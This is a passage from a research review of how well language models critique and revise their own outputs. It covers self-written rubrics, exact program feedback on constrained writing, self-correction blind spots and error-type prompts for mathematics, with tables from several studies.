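A simpler precaution is to use a checklist only when the judge's verdicts are inconsistent. Furuhashi and colleagues had eight judges give ten verdicts on each case and added a checklist, written by GPT-4o, only if the verdicts varied enough. For choices between two responses, using checklists this way made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. For scoring single responses on a five-point scale, it made no significant difference in any combination. The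 human scores on that task were inconsistent, with correlations between annotators of only 0.35 on easy requests and 0.52 on hard ones.

### Testing the criteria on sample responses

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubricon* that models can't reliably judge their own rubrics, so the method they propose tests rubrics on actual responses. GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics for a task, and each is applied to five responses from a strong model and three from a weak one. If four of the strong model's responses and one of the weak model's meet a criterion, the pass rates are 80% and 33%, so the criterion separates the two models well. The method keeps the rubric with the largest average difference in pass rates, adds missing criteria, then removes any that the weak model's responses pass clearly more often than the strong model's.

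To measure quality, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight new responses by the generated rubric and by an expert's rubric. The average rank correlation was 0.359 for a first draft, 0.408 after one round of improvement and 0.428 after two.

Most of the first round's gain came from two steps that don't require comparing strong and weak models. In one, the model writes deliberately bad responses whose flaws the rubric might not cover. In the other, it writes a response that meets every criterion. A fresh call to a model, which sees only the task and the response, then lists what is wrong or missing, and the method turns those faults into new criteria. These two steps raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.395, while choosing the best draft by pass rates had added only 0.005. A model seems to find missing criteria more easily by looking at a flawed response than by rereading its rubric.

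The improved rubrics still agree only moderately with the experts' rubrics. On *RubricBench*, the human-preferred response scored higher under them in 59.8% of the comparisons where the two scores clearly differed. The model also drafted its rubrics using sample responses and, for some tasks, an expert's reasoning or answer, which a self-critic would lack.

### Where self-written criteria work

Self-written criteria produce larger gains when the prompt contains the information needed to write them. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes programs that call several software tools and has the tools' documentation from the start. A program might pass "-pool" to a hotel-booking tool to mean "no pool". The tool accepts this without an error, but the documentation doesn't allow it. The model turns the documentation into a checklist for the task, checks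 its program against the list before running it, and repairs what fails.

Averaged over seven models, a single attempt succeeded on 62% of tasks, and choosing the best of five attempts did no better. Free-form critique reached 64%. Using a general rubric in the same loop raised success to 78%, and having the model write its own rubric for each task raised it to 86%. The general rubric therefore added 14 points, and tailoring the criteria added another 8. Success barely changed on another benchmark, where most tasks need only one tool call. When the documentation gave wrong parameter names, self-written rubrics did worse than the competing methods, because the model had turned those errors into criteria.

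Medical advice depends much more on knowledge from outside the request. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B critique responses to 254 health questions and a smaller model revise them. The responses initially met 59% of the criteria written by physicians. Critique without a rubric raised this by 5.5 points. A rubric that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone raised it by 6.7, about one point more, and a rubric based on retrieved medical sources raised it by 9.2. The physicians' rubrics raised it by 15.2, but the responses were also graded against those rubrics.

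The missing criteria were often specific clinical requirements. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote a rubric directly from the question, it covered 6% of what the physicians required. It covered 50% when it had retrieved sources and a separate step checked the drafted rubric for gaps. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that models capture the general intent of health questions but miss the detailed clinical criteria, and that showing them rubrics for similar questions helps.

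A model that writes its own criteria still benefits from turning requirements it already has into separate checks. This raises scores by a point or two on ordinary instructions, and by more on programs with detailed documentation. In mathematics, the benefit depends on finding a test that is easier than solving the problem again. For medical advice, safety and requests with missing information, someone usually has to supply what the model overlooked, but they may not need to write much. On *RubricBench*, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% accuracy with two randomly chosen items from each human rubric, compared with 58% using its own complete list.

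## Failures that remain when the standard is known

Telling a model what it overlooked helps only if the model can act on that information. Several experiments test this by making sure the model has the standard, so any remaining failure must have another cause. Some also tell the model exactly what is wrong with its draft.

### Exact reports of every violation

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, from September 2026, Jiang and colleagues asked 19 models to write texts under constraints that a program can check. There were 480 cases in each of three families:

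- Exact length: reach a word count between 10 and 500 and keep three to five given words or phrases.
- Lexical: include given words, sometimes at given positions or at the ends of sentences.
- Compositional: write a set number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within length limits.

The models saw the constraints before writing anything. After each failed draft, the program listed every remaining violation and the model revised, up to eight times. The same program decided whether a draft succeeded, so its feedback was always correct and complete. The table shows the percentage of cases solved after the first draft and after the last revision.

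| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 | 69.0 |
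| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

A known standard and a complete list of faults are not enough for weaker models to fix their drafts, but they nearly always are for the strongest models of 2026, at least when the constraints are simple and a program does the checking. Even GPT-5.6 Sol needed the feedback, because 95% of its first drafts failed the length task although it knew the required length from the start.

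The program detects all the errors here, so the models differ only in how well they repair them. With eight chances to revise, a model with a modest repair rate can still reach a high final success rate. After a single revision, Llama 3.1 8B had solved only 12.5% of the length tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.4%.

Model size doesn't explain the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beat Qwen3 32B by almost 20 points on average. This may be partly because the researchers switched off the optional reasoning mode in the models they ran themselves, including Qwen3, so these scores may understate what Qwen3 can do.

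Better first drafts don't explain Llama's lead either, because Llama still led when Jiang and colleagues had it and another model revise the same drafts on 240 length tasks. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 17.1%. Starting from GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 85.4% and GLM in 8.3%. Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points across all six comparisons.

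Each model kept its own chat format in this test, and the format can greatly affect results. In a separate comparison with identical constraints, the same Llama model solved 79.0% of the length tasks with its own format and 47.7% with a plain-text one.

### A correction by word count

Here is an invented case of the length task. The text must have exactly ten words and include "museum", "five" and "Monday".

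| Draft | Text | Words | The program's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The museum opens at nine and closes at five every day except Monday. | 13 | Delete 3 words |
| 1 | The museum is open from nine to five every day. | 10 | "Monday" is missing |
| 2 | The museum is open from nine to five, except on Monday. | 11 | Delete 1 word |
| 3 | The museum is open nine to five, except on Monday. | 10 | No violations |

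The first revision makes exactly the requested cut but drops a required word, and the second restores the word but makes the text too long again. The feedback is correct and easy to understand each time, but the model has to change one property of the text without disturbing another.

Jiang and colleagues tested how models respond to such requests by varying only the target length for fixed drafts. The program's requests were for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. They plotted the requested change against the median actual change. A perfect reviser would produce a straight line on which the two are equal.

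The curves differed greatly between models, but each model's curve looked similar on a second set of texts. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time, but 21.1% of its edits left the text further from the target length, usually because the model overshot. Qwen3 8B moved in the right direction only 47.4% of the time and left the word count unchanged 49.8% of the time. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request from deleting ten words to adding twenty.

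Qwen3 8B seemed to encode whether it should lengthen or shorten the draft. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it began to write. On new cases, the classifier correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short 88% of the time. The classifier may have picked up only traces of the report's wording, and information present in a model need not affect what it writes. But the result suggests that the model had more trouble making the edit than reading the request.

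Gemma 2 9B solved only 29.6% of the length tasks, even though its median edits were close to the requested changes whether it was lengthening or shortening text. An edit fails if it misses the target by even one word or drops a required phrase.

### Returning to drafts that already failed

In the museum example, a model could respond to the third report by going back to draft 1, which has ten words but no "Monday". The program would report the missing word, the model might return to draft 2, and this could repeat until the revisions ran out.

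Models often repeated an entire earlier draft word for word. This happened at least once in 84.8% of the failed length tasks, 78.7% of the failed lexical tasks and 90.2% of the failed compositional tasks. More than half of the failed length tasks ended with the same draft three times in a row. The models the researchers ran themselves always output the most likely next word, which probably made repetition more common than it would be with some randomness.

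Models that repeated themselves rarely recovered. On length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, a model that had only repeated itself had about 20 times lower estimated odds of later success than one that had never repeated itself, after adjustment for factors such as the remaining error. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 selected failures to as many as 32 revisions, but only 12 succeeded, 10 of them Llama's.

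The models might repeat themselves because they can still see their failed drafts. When the researchers deleted the earlier conversation and kept only the task, the current draft and its report, the chance that the next draft would be new rose by 42.2 percentage points for Llama and 49.2 for GLM. But final success on these hard cases rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. On other constraints, deleting the history sometimes made models repeat themselves more.

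*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar effect in small models that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, the models repeated the call exactly in 19% of cases, although none of them would have written it before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call, regardless of the message that followed. A model that critiques its own draft normally has the faulty text in its context too, so the critique may have to overcome the same tendency to copy.

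### Critiques written with the right answer in view

Most critiques are prose about reasoning or facts, which is more ambiguous than a word count. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use critiques from a critic that knows the answer. When a solver model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a full solution where one existed, and had to explain the error without revealing the final answer. A filter masked the answer if the critique included it anyway. The solver then saw all its earlier attempts and critiques and tried again, for up to ten rounds.

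The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The researchers estimated the score each would reach if it used all the sound feedback. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25% below that score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

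GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected answer would find the right one by the fourth attempt. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% with detailed critiques and 85.9% when told only that its answer was wrong. Unless its answers were unreadable, every remaining failure means that it repeated options it had already been told were wrong. The researchers observed models staying with the same one or two options across many rounds, and a better criterion could hardly have helped with that.

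Detailed critiques still helped a lot. Maverick solved eight more of the 30 AIME problems with them than with the bare verdict, a gain of 26.7 points. Stechly and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations often added little. The results may differ because a critique based on a full solution reveals part of the method.

Another model, o4-mini, sorted the problems that Claude had still not solved by likely cause. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the task and version of Claude, to Claude not following sound feedback, and up to 30.8% to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications.

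However, some of this apparent resistance may come from missing knowledge. In one example, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answered wheat. The critique couldn't name the expected crop but described it as the cereal that had first triggered the change, and the model answered wheat again. That hint would have helped little if the model didn't know the expected answer. *Feedback Friction* therefore controls for knowledge of the standard, since the model knows its answer is wrong, but not for knowledge of the subject.

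The multiplication tasks are less open to this objection. In one, the solvers multiplied five-digit numbers in base 16. The feedback showed the partial products and masked only the final sum, but no model solved more than 20% of the problems within ten rounds. The feedback on this task was sometimes faulty, which lowered the estimated ceiling, but the models still fell short of it.

Overconfidence may explain part of models' resistance to correction. The first version of *Feedback Friction* found no clear link between a model's confidence and its failure to improve. The later version, published at NeurIPS 2025, measured confidence by how much a model's answers to the same question varied in meaning, and found that models resisted correction more when they were confident. Making the solver generate 25 answers and discard those it had already tried helped, but did not fully solve the problem.

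Stronger models generally need less help and make better use of it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a large and a small model improve faulty responses. On natural examples, the large model fixed 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it, while the small model fixed 26% without feedback and 53% with it. The small model gained more, but it still fixed fewer problems with feedback than the large model did without it.

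### The same error in someone else's text

In the experiments described so far, someone else found the fault. When the model has to find it, success can depend on who appears to have written the text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this with 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. Tsui placed the same wrong answer either in the user's turn or at the start of the model's own, then let the model continue. One model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it was in the user's turn, but ended its reply without correcting it when the claim was in its own turn.

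The table shows how often the models went on to reach the right answer, in percent. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Test | Error in the model's turn | Same error in the user's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics, planted errors | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics, errors from real model solutions | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

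Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of successful corrections lost when the error moves from the user's turn to the model's, and it averaged 64.5%. Missing criteria can't explain it, because the question, the error and the standard of correctness are the same in both conditions. Adding "Wait", which contains no criterion, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

The likely cause is that ordinary training examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, while the examples used to train reasoning models often do. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and when Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples of this kind, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

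These results overstate how much an error's apparent author matters for self-critique in practice. Nobody asked the models to check anything, so the test measures spontaneous correction. The errors were also planted. When Tsui took errors that small models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author was not enough to get the models to correct most of their own mistakes, and they may have lacked the knowledge to correct them.

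In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary self-critique, since they always asked the model to check its reasoning. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the cases where it continued without correcting the claim. They then told the model to audit its work and name any wrong intermediate result. In some conditions, the prompt also contained an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model explicitly rejected the claim.

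| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Copy from the user | Copy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0.0 | 93.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

At least one new label produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with the best label adding between 23 and 93 points. Each combination had at most 30 cases.

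Copying the claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from that. With Qwen2.5 72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, setting it apart with neutral markup added 23.3, and labelling it as memory added 53.3. Drawing attention to the claim therefore explains some of the gain, but the memory label adds another 30 points over neutral markup.

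General warnings did not have the same effect. When the prompt named the type of error by saying that intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, Qwen rejected the false claim in none of the 30 cases. This was even worse than the ordinary audit, possibly because the warning replaced the instruction to name any wrong result.

The scoring makes the effect look more useful than it is. Models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and the judge counted this as a failure. The labels made no significant difference when only the final answers were scored. Relabelling mostly made models report an error, which matters if a person or another program will use the reasoning, but it did not reliably improve the answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rejected the false claim every time under every label.

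The label also matters for the four-cell experiment described earlier. When a draft is moved into a new conversation to hide the criteria, it appears as the user's text. If the version with criteria stays in the original conversation, the two versions differ in apparent author as well as in criteria, and that difference could hide a real benefit from the criteria. Both versions should therefore start in a new conversation.

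## Naming error types in mathematics

If "correct" is too broad a standard for a critic of mathematics, a list of common mistakes could make it more specific. Anyone can write such a list without knowing the answer to a particular problem, so it could direct the critic's attention without revealing that answer. But naming a type of error does not always help, as Chen and colleagues found when they warned Qwen2.5 72B about its arithmetic.

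### Nine kinds of planted mistake

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines nine error types for school mathematics. Most of the examples below come from the paper's prompts.

| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 48 ÷ 2 = 12 |
| Counting | Saturday and Sunday make three days |
| Wrong value from the question | Using 5 miles when the question gives 4 |
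| Contradictory step | Using 140 minutes after working out 120 |
| Invented information | Adding 20 minutes for traffic that the question never mentions |
| Unit conversion | Treating an hour as 50 minutes |
| Wrong operator | Adding 3 to a total instead of dividing it by 3 |
| Confused formula | Using a door's perimeter as its area |
| Missing step | Adding 2 hours to 24 minutes without converting the hours |

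For each error type, GPT-4 then planted one error in each of 100 correct solutions from GSM8K and 100 from MathQA, a harder problem set, for a total of 1,800. Human reviewers checked 180 of these and found that 92.5% contained exactly the intended error. Models had to classify each solution as right or wrong and correct the wrong ones. Li and colleagues report that giving models the error type raised their correction accuracy by 47.9% on average.

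That average is relative, and the results behind it differ widely. The table shows percentages for prompts without worked examples, first without and then with the error type named. The last column is an average over the nine error types.

| Model | GSM8K, corrected | MathQA, corrected | MathQA, called wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.1 → 92.2 | 83.4 → 84.7 | 95 → 96 |
| GLM-4 | 85.3 → 91.2 | 69.2 → 69.4 | 92 → 95 |
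| GPT-3.5 | 29.6 → 47.7 | 27.4 → 40.2 | 38 → 85 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.7 → 84.4 | 8.2 → 68.0 | 11 → 92 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 6.7 → 7.1 | 3.9 → 4.1 | 79 → 79 |

The headline average gain of 47.9% also seems to come from an uneven comparison. The published scores yield that figure only if the prompts that name the error type contain no worked examples and the prompts that omit it contain two. When neither prompt has examples, the average gain is about 42%. Excluding Gemini Pro lowers that average to about 10%.

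### A hint that gives away the verdict

The correction prompts in the paper's appendix named the type of error that GPT-4 had planted in the solution, instead of listing all nine types. For a calculation error, the prompt also explained that the numbers and operators in the faulty step were right and only the result was wrong. A model given this hint is told that the solution contains a mistake, what kind it is and what to leave alone. A model critiquing its own draft would have to diagnose the draft to get the same information.

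Gemini Pro's improvement on MathQA came almost entirely from being told that there was a mistake. Without that hint, it judged only 11% of the wrong solutions to be incorrect, but it corrected about 76% of those. With the hint, it judged 92% to be incorrect and corrected 74% of them. The hint therefore raised the detection rate in the revision formula and left the repair rate almost unchanged.

GPT-3.5 also detected far more errors with the hint, but it corrected 48% of those it detected, down from 72% without the hint. LLaMA-2-7B labeled most solutions wrong with or without the hint and corrected hardly any of them, presumably because it couldn't solve the problems. GPT-4 detected nearly every error without the hint, so the hint could improve its detection only slightly.

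Li and colleagues did not include a control prompt that revealed only that an error existed, which would have shown how much naming the error type helped. Every solution in the correction test was also wrong, so the test did not penalize models for assuming there was an error. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, one prompt asked models to mark the homework of a student who was very weak at mathematics. On GSM8K, this prompt lowered GPT-3.5's F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, from 0.76 to 0.54. GPT-4's score fell from 0.88 to 0.81, while Gemini Pro's rose slightly.

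In another of their tasks, which is closer to what a self-critic could do, the models received definitions of all nine error types and had to name the one that applied. GPT-4 named the correct type for 52% of the GSM8K solutions, although it could find the faulty step in 84%. GPT-3.5 often mistook other types for calculation errors, and on average the models correctly labelled only 3% of missing-step errors. Reversing the order of the list raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 28%.

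The full list may still have helped some models detect more errors. GPT-3.5 called 74% of the GSM8K solutions wrong when it had the list, compared with 60% under a similar prompt to locate the error instead. For GLM-4, the figures were 94% and 82%. But the comparison included no correct solutions, so these increases could reflect either better detection or just a greater tendency to call any solution wrong.

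### Five questions drawn from 583 failures

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, began with a model's own mistakes. They ran Llama-3.3-70B on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and excluded cases where it ran out of space before answering. They then sorted 583 wrong answers by hand into 21 classes of error, in five groups. Some answers contained more than one kind of error.

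| Group | Number | Most common class |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 | Applying a theorem that does not fit (77) |
| Understanding the problem | 185 | Misreading a figure, table or graph (69) |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | Wrong numerical calculation (61) |
| Mathematical knowledge | 32 | Misremembering a theorem or formula (19) |
| Other | 52 | Copying the final answer wrongly (37) |

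Llama seldom failed because it had forgotten some mathematics. More often it ignored a condition in the problem or used a theorem without checking that the theorem applied. Yoshida and colleagues turned eight of the most relevant classes into five questions, which ask the model to check at each step whether:

- it has extracted every condition from the text;
- it has assumed anything that the problem does not state;
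- it has verified the prerequisites of each theorem and formula;
- the work satisfies all the conditions and prerequisites of the problem;
- it is clear what each step does and why it is valid.

These eight classes account for about half of the errors. None of the questions deals with arithmetic or with reading figures.

One of the problems shows how such a question can help. A friend has at least 200 eggs. Packing them in boxes of 12 leaves one egg over, and so does packing them in boxes of 13. What is the smallest number of eggs the friend could have?

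The number of eggs minus one must be a multiple of both 12 and 13, and therefore of 156. With the default prompt, Llama took the smallest multiple and answered 156 + 1 = 157, which satisfies both packing conditions but is below the minimum of 200. A general instruction to pay attention produced exactly the same solution. With the five questions, Llama first stated that there were at least 200 eggs. It later reached 157, identified this as too small and added another 156 to get 313, the right answer.

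The question about conditions mentions neither the 200 eggs nor the method, so it reveals none of the solution. Llama could evidently use the condition once it had identified it. This is a clearer example of a criterion directing attention than most checklist items in *RefineBench*, which often contain part of the answer.

### What the specific wording added

To see how much the error types contributed, Yoshida and colleagues compared four prompts on 4,300 problems from the MATH test set. The default prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other three added a general request to pay attention, two broad questions about logic and understanding, or the five specific questions. The table gives the average number of wrong answers over ten runs.

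| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1110.9 | 691.7 | 2058.1 |
| "Pay attention" | 1104.8 | 596.2 | 2067.7 |
| Two broad questions | 1102.0 | 473.8 | 2067.0 |
| Five specific questions | 1078.5 | 442.5 | 2021.6 |
| Accuracy gained, default to specific (points) | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

The five questions beat every other prompt on all three models, and the differences are statistically significant. But for Llama and Gemma, the questions prevented fewer than 40 mistakes in 4,300 problems. Llama still got about a quarter of the problems wrong.

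Comparing the specific questions with the broad ones gives the best estimate of what detailed error types add. The difference is 0.5 points for Llama, 0.7 for Qwen and 1.1 for Gemma, a small but fairly consistent benefit. Most of Qwen's larger gain came from the request to pay attention, which names no error and added 2.2 points, and from the broad questions, which added another 2.8.

A limit on output length may partly explain Qwen's odd response to such a vague request. Yoshida and colleagues stopped each answer at 8,192 tokens. Qwen3 can reason at great length before answering, and a solution cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. Its default score also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 72 wrong answers, against 15 for Llama and 12 for Gemma. If the longer prompts led Qwen to finish sooner, they would have raised its score without improving its mathematics.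 The paper does not report how many answers were cut off, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A prompt could also have changed a model's score by changing how the model wrote its final answer, because the main experiment accepted only exact matches. A second model checked whether differently written answers were equivalent, but only during the manual analysis.

The comparison also favours the specific prompt somewhat. Yoshida and colleagues tuned only that prompt's wording, using Llama's results on 700 separate problems. They had also derived the error classes from Llama's failures on the full test set, which includes many of the 4,300 problems in the comparison. This is probably not a serious flaw, because the questions are very general and Qwen and Gemma, whose results were not used to design them, benefited at least as much as Llama.

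A more important limit on the experiment as evidence about self-critique is that the questions were in the first prompt, so they guided the writing of the draft. The egg solution shows that a model may check its work as it goes, but Yoshida and colleagues did not give the questions to a critic reading a finished draft. They also did not classify the remaining errors, so it is unclear whether the named types became rarer.

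The models are also much weaker than the best models of 2026. Newer reasoning models may already check whether they have used every condition, in which case the prompt would add less.

### Warnings chosen for each problem

In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to match the warnings to each problem instead of using a fixed set of questions for all problems. They collected 304,865 wrong solutions by 15 models, and GPT-4o described the errors in each. In their method, called error-aware prompting, a model first lists the mathematical topics involved in a new question. The system then finds descriptions of past errors on those topics and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

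| Model | MATH, ordinary prompt (%) | MATH, with warnings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 71.1 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 78.2 |

These gains are suspiciously large for the weaker models. The four scores span 25 points without the warnings and less than 2 points with them, so a small model almost matched GPT-4o. A reminder of common pitfalls seems unlikely to have this effect, and leakage is a more likely explanation. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it described each error, and the collection includes failed solutions to MATH problems. The published retrieval procedure has no step that excludes descriptions of errors on the question the model is answering, and such a description could reveal much of the solution.

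Two further tests partly address this concern. In the first, three Qwen3 models that had contributed no errors to the collection improved by 3.7 to 5.9 points, but they too were answering MATH problems. The second test is better evidence that descriptions of old mistakes can help with new problems, because it used multiple-choice questions from a separate dataset and GPT-4o still improved by more than 7%.

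The warnings also led models to question or correct their reasoning more often. In a sample of 100 MATH problems, GPT-4o did so in none of its solutions under the ordinary prompt and in 73% with the warnings. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate rose from 2% to 54%. The content of the warnings may not have been the only cause, since a list of past mistakes might also work as a general cue to reconsider, like the word "Wait" in Tsui's experiments.

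The choice of warnings seems to matter. Sun and colleagues report that warning the model about a fixed set of errors made it less accurate than the ordinary prompt did. This appears to conflict with Yoshida and colleagues, who found that fixed questions helped. One possible reason is that describing an unrelated mistake distracts the model, whereas a question such as "have you used all the conditions?" applies to almost every problem.

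Broad labels also make poor criteria. GPT-4o classified errors correctly 36% of the time using a fixed set of nine categories, and 83% of the time using categories that Sun and colleagues derived from the models' mistakes. They attribute the difference to vague labels such as "hallucination", which can cover many different faults.

A list of error types can also become outdated. Misunderstood requirements made up 11.9% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 4.8% of those made by o1-mini, an early reasoning model. None of GPT-3.5's errors came from failing to consider boundary cases, but 2.3% of GPT-4o's did, so a list based on GPT-3.5's errors would have missed that type.

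### When the model makes the diagnosis

Li and colleagues told models which type of error to fix, whereas in *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) GPT-4 has to work this out. The system has GPT-4 solve a problem five times and measures how often the answers agree. GPT-4 also rates its confidence in each step and checks whether each step follows from the one before. If these signals suggest a mistake, the system classifies it as an arithmetic error, a gap in the logic or a false premise. It then asks GPT-4 to redo the calculation, supply the missing reasoning or re-examine the premise, depending on the error. The system allows up to three revisions and returns to an earlier version if the signals get worse.

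On a set of 440 reasoning tasks, the full system reached 79.8% accuracy. Replacing its three types of repair instruction with generic ones lowered accuracy to 74.2% and raised the share of tasks in which a revision scored worse on the system's own measure from 8.2% to 14.8%. Since GPT-4 makes the diagnosis without an answer key, the 5.6-point difference in accuracy is better evidence that error types help than the gains reported by Li and colleagues.

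But the tasks suit the method unusually well, because GPT-4 wrote them from templates and most contain one planted error of a type the system recognises. Ordinary drafts have less predictable errors. Wu and colleagues also tested the system on MATH, where it scored 59.6% compared with 55.2% for Self-Refine, but the system also sampled repeatedly and could undo revisions, so this comparison does not show how much the error types contributed.

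The paper's own example also raises doubts about the value of the label. A shop takes 20% off a price and then 15% off the reduced price, and GPT-4 adds the two for a total discount of 35%. The system labels this an arithmetic error, although 20 + 15 is 35. The repair instruction then states that the second discount applies to the reduced price. GPT-4 multiplies 0.80 by 0.85 to get 0.68 and correctly answers 32%. The instruction to redo the calculation would probably not have been enough, but the specific diagnosis helped because it already contained the idea needed for the solution.

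### Finding the faulty step

An error type describes what to look for, but the critic still has to find the error. Tyen and colleagues studied five tasks, only one of which involved arithmetic. On that task, GPT-4 found mistakes with 41 to 44% accuracy, depending on the prompt. When PaLM 2 was told which step was wrong and restarted from there, it corrected 18% of its wrong answers and made none of the 45 right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected 11% of the wrong answers and made 9% of the right ones wrong.

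An imperfect critic can still be useful. Tyen and colleagues simulated critics of varying accuracy and found that, on most tasks, restarting fixed more answers than it broke once the critic correctly located 60 to 70% of mistakes. On arithmetic, GPT-4 fell well short of that, as did a small model they trained to find mistakes in the other four tasks, which located 26%.

A worked solution contains far more information than any list of error types, so it should make the faulty step much easier to find. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this with 1,002 wrong solutions to school problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to MATH problems from the PRM800K dataset. They asked six models to name the first wrong step. The models had either no reference, a correct worked solution, or a corrected version of the wrong solution, which they had written themselves using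 the worked solution. The table shows accuracy on PRM800K, where random guessing scored 9.5%.

| Model | No reference (%) | Worked solution (%) | Corrected version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

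Giving GPT-4o the complete solution raised its accuracy by only 4.4 points, though accuracy on the school problems rose more, from 54.5% to 63.6%. These figures show that a model can be given the right answer, and a way to reach it, and still not find where another attempt went wrong. They do not measure whether a model can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is trivial with the worked solution.

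Two solutions to the same problem may have little in common. In one example, the wrong solution takes six steps and introduces an unknown *x*, while the worked solution takes three steps and never mentions *x*, so the models can't simply compare them line by line. The corrected version keeps the original approach and changes only what is necessary, which makes the first difference easier to see. This suggests that a standard is more useful when it matches the structure of the draft.

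But writing that version requires some skill at correction. Qwen2.5 72B Math, a model trained to solve mathematical problems, often left the faulty step unchanged and added false steps later to reach the known answer. On the school problems, its accuracy fell from 45.0% without a reference to 19.1% with its corrected versions. In one such case, it got the faulty step right when it solved the problem from scratch. Across all the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to locate an error in it.

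Srivatsa and colleagues also found that the type of error affected which step models named as wrong. When a solution was based on a misreading of the question, the models tended to name a step much later than the one where the misreading began. They may have treated the misreading as correct until it led to something visibly odd. If so, asking about the problem's conditions before the first step, as in the prompt by Yoshida and colleagues, may help more than asking about them in a critique of the finished solution.

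## Checking written proofs against a grading standard

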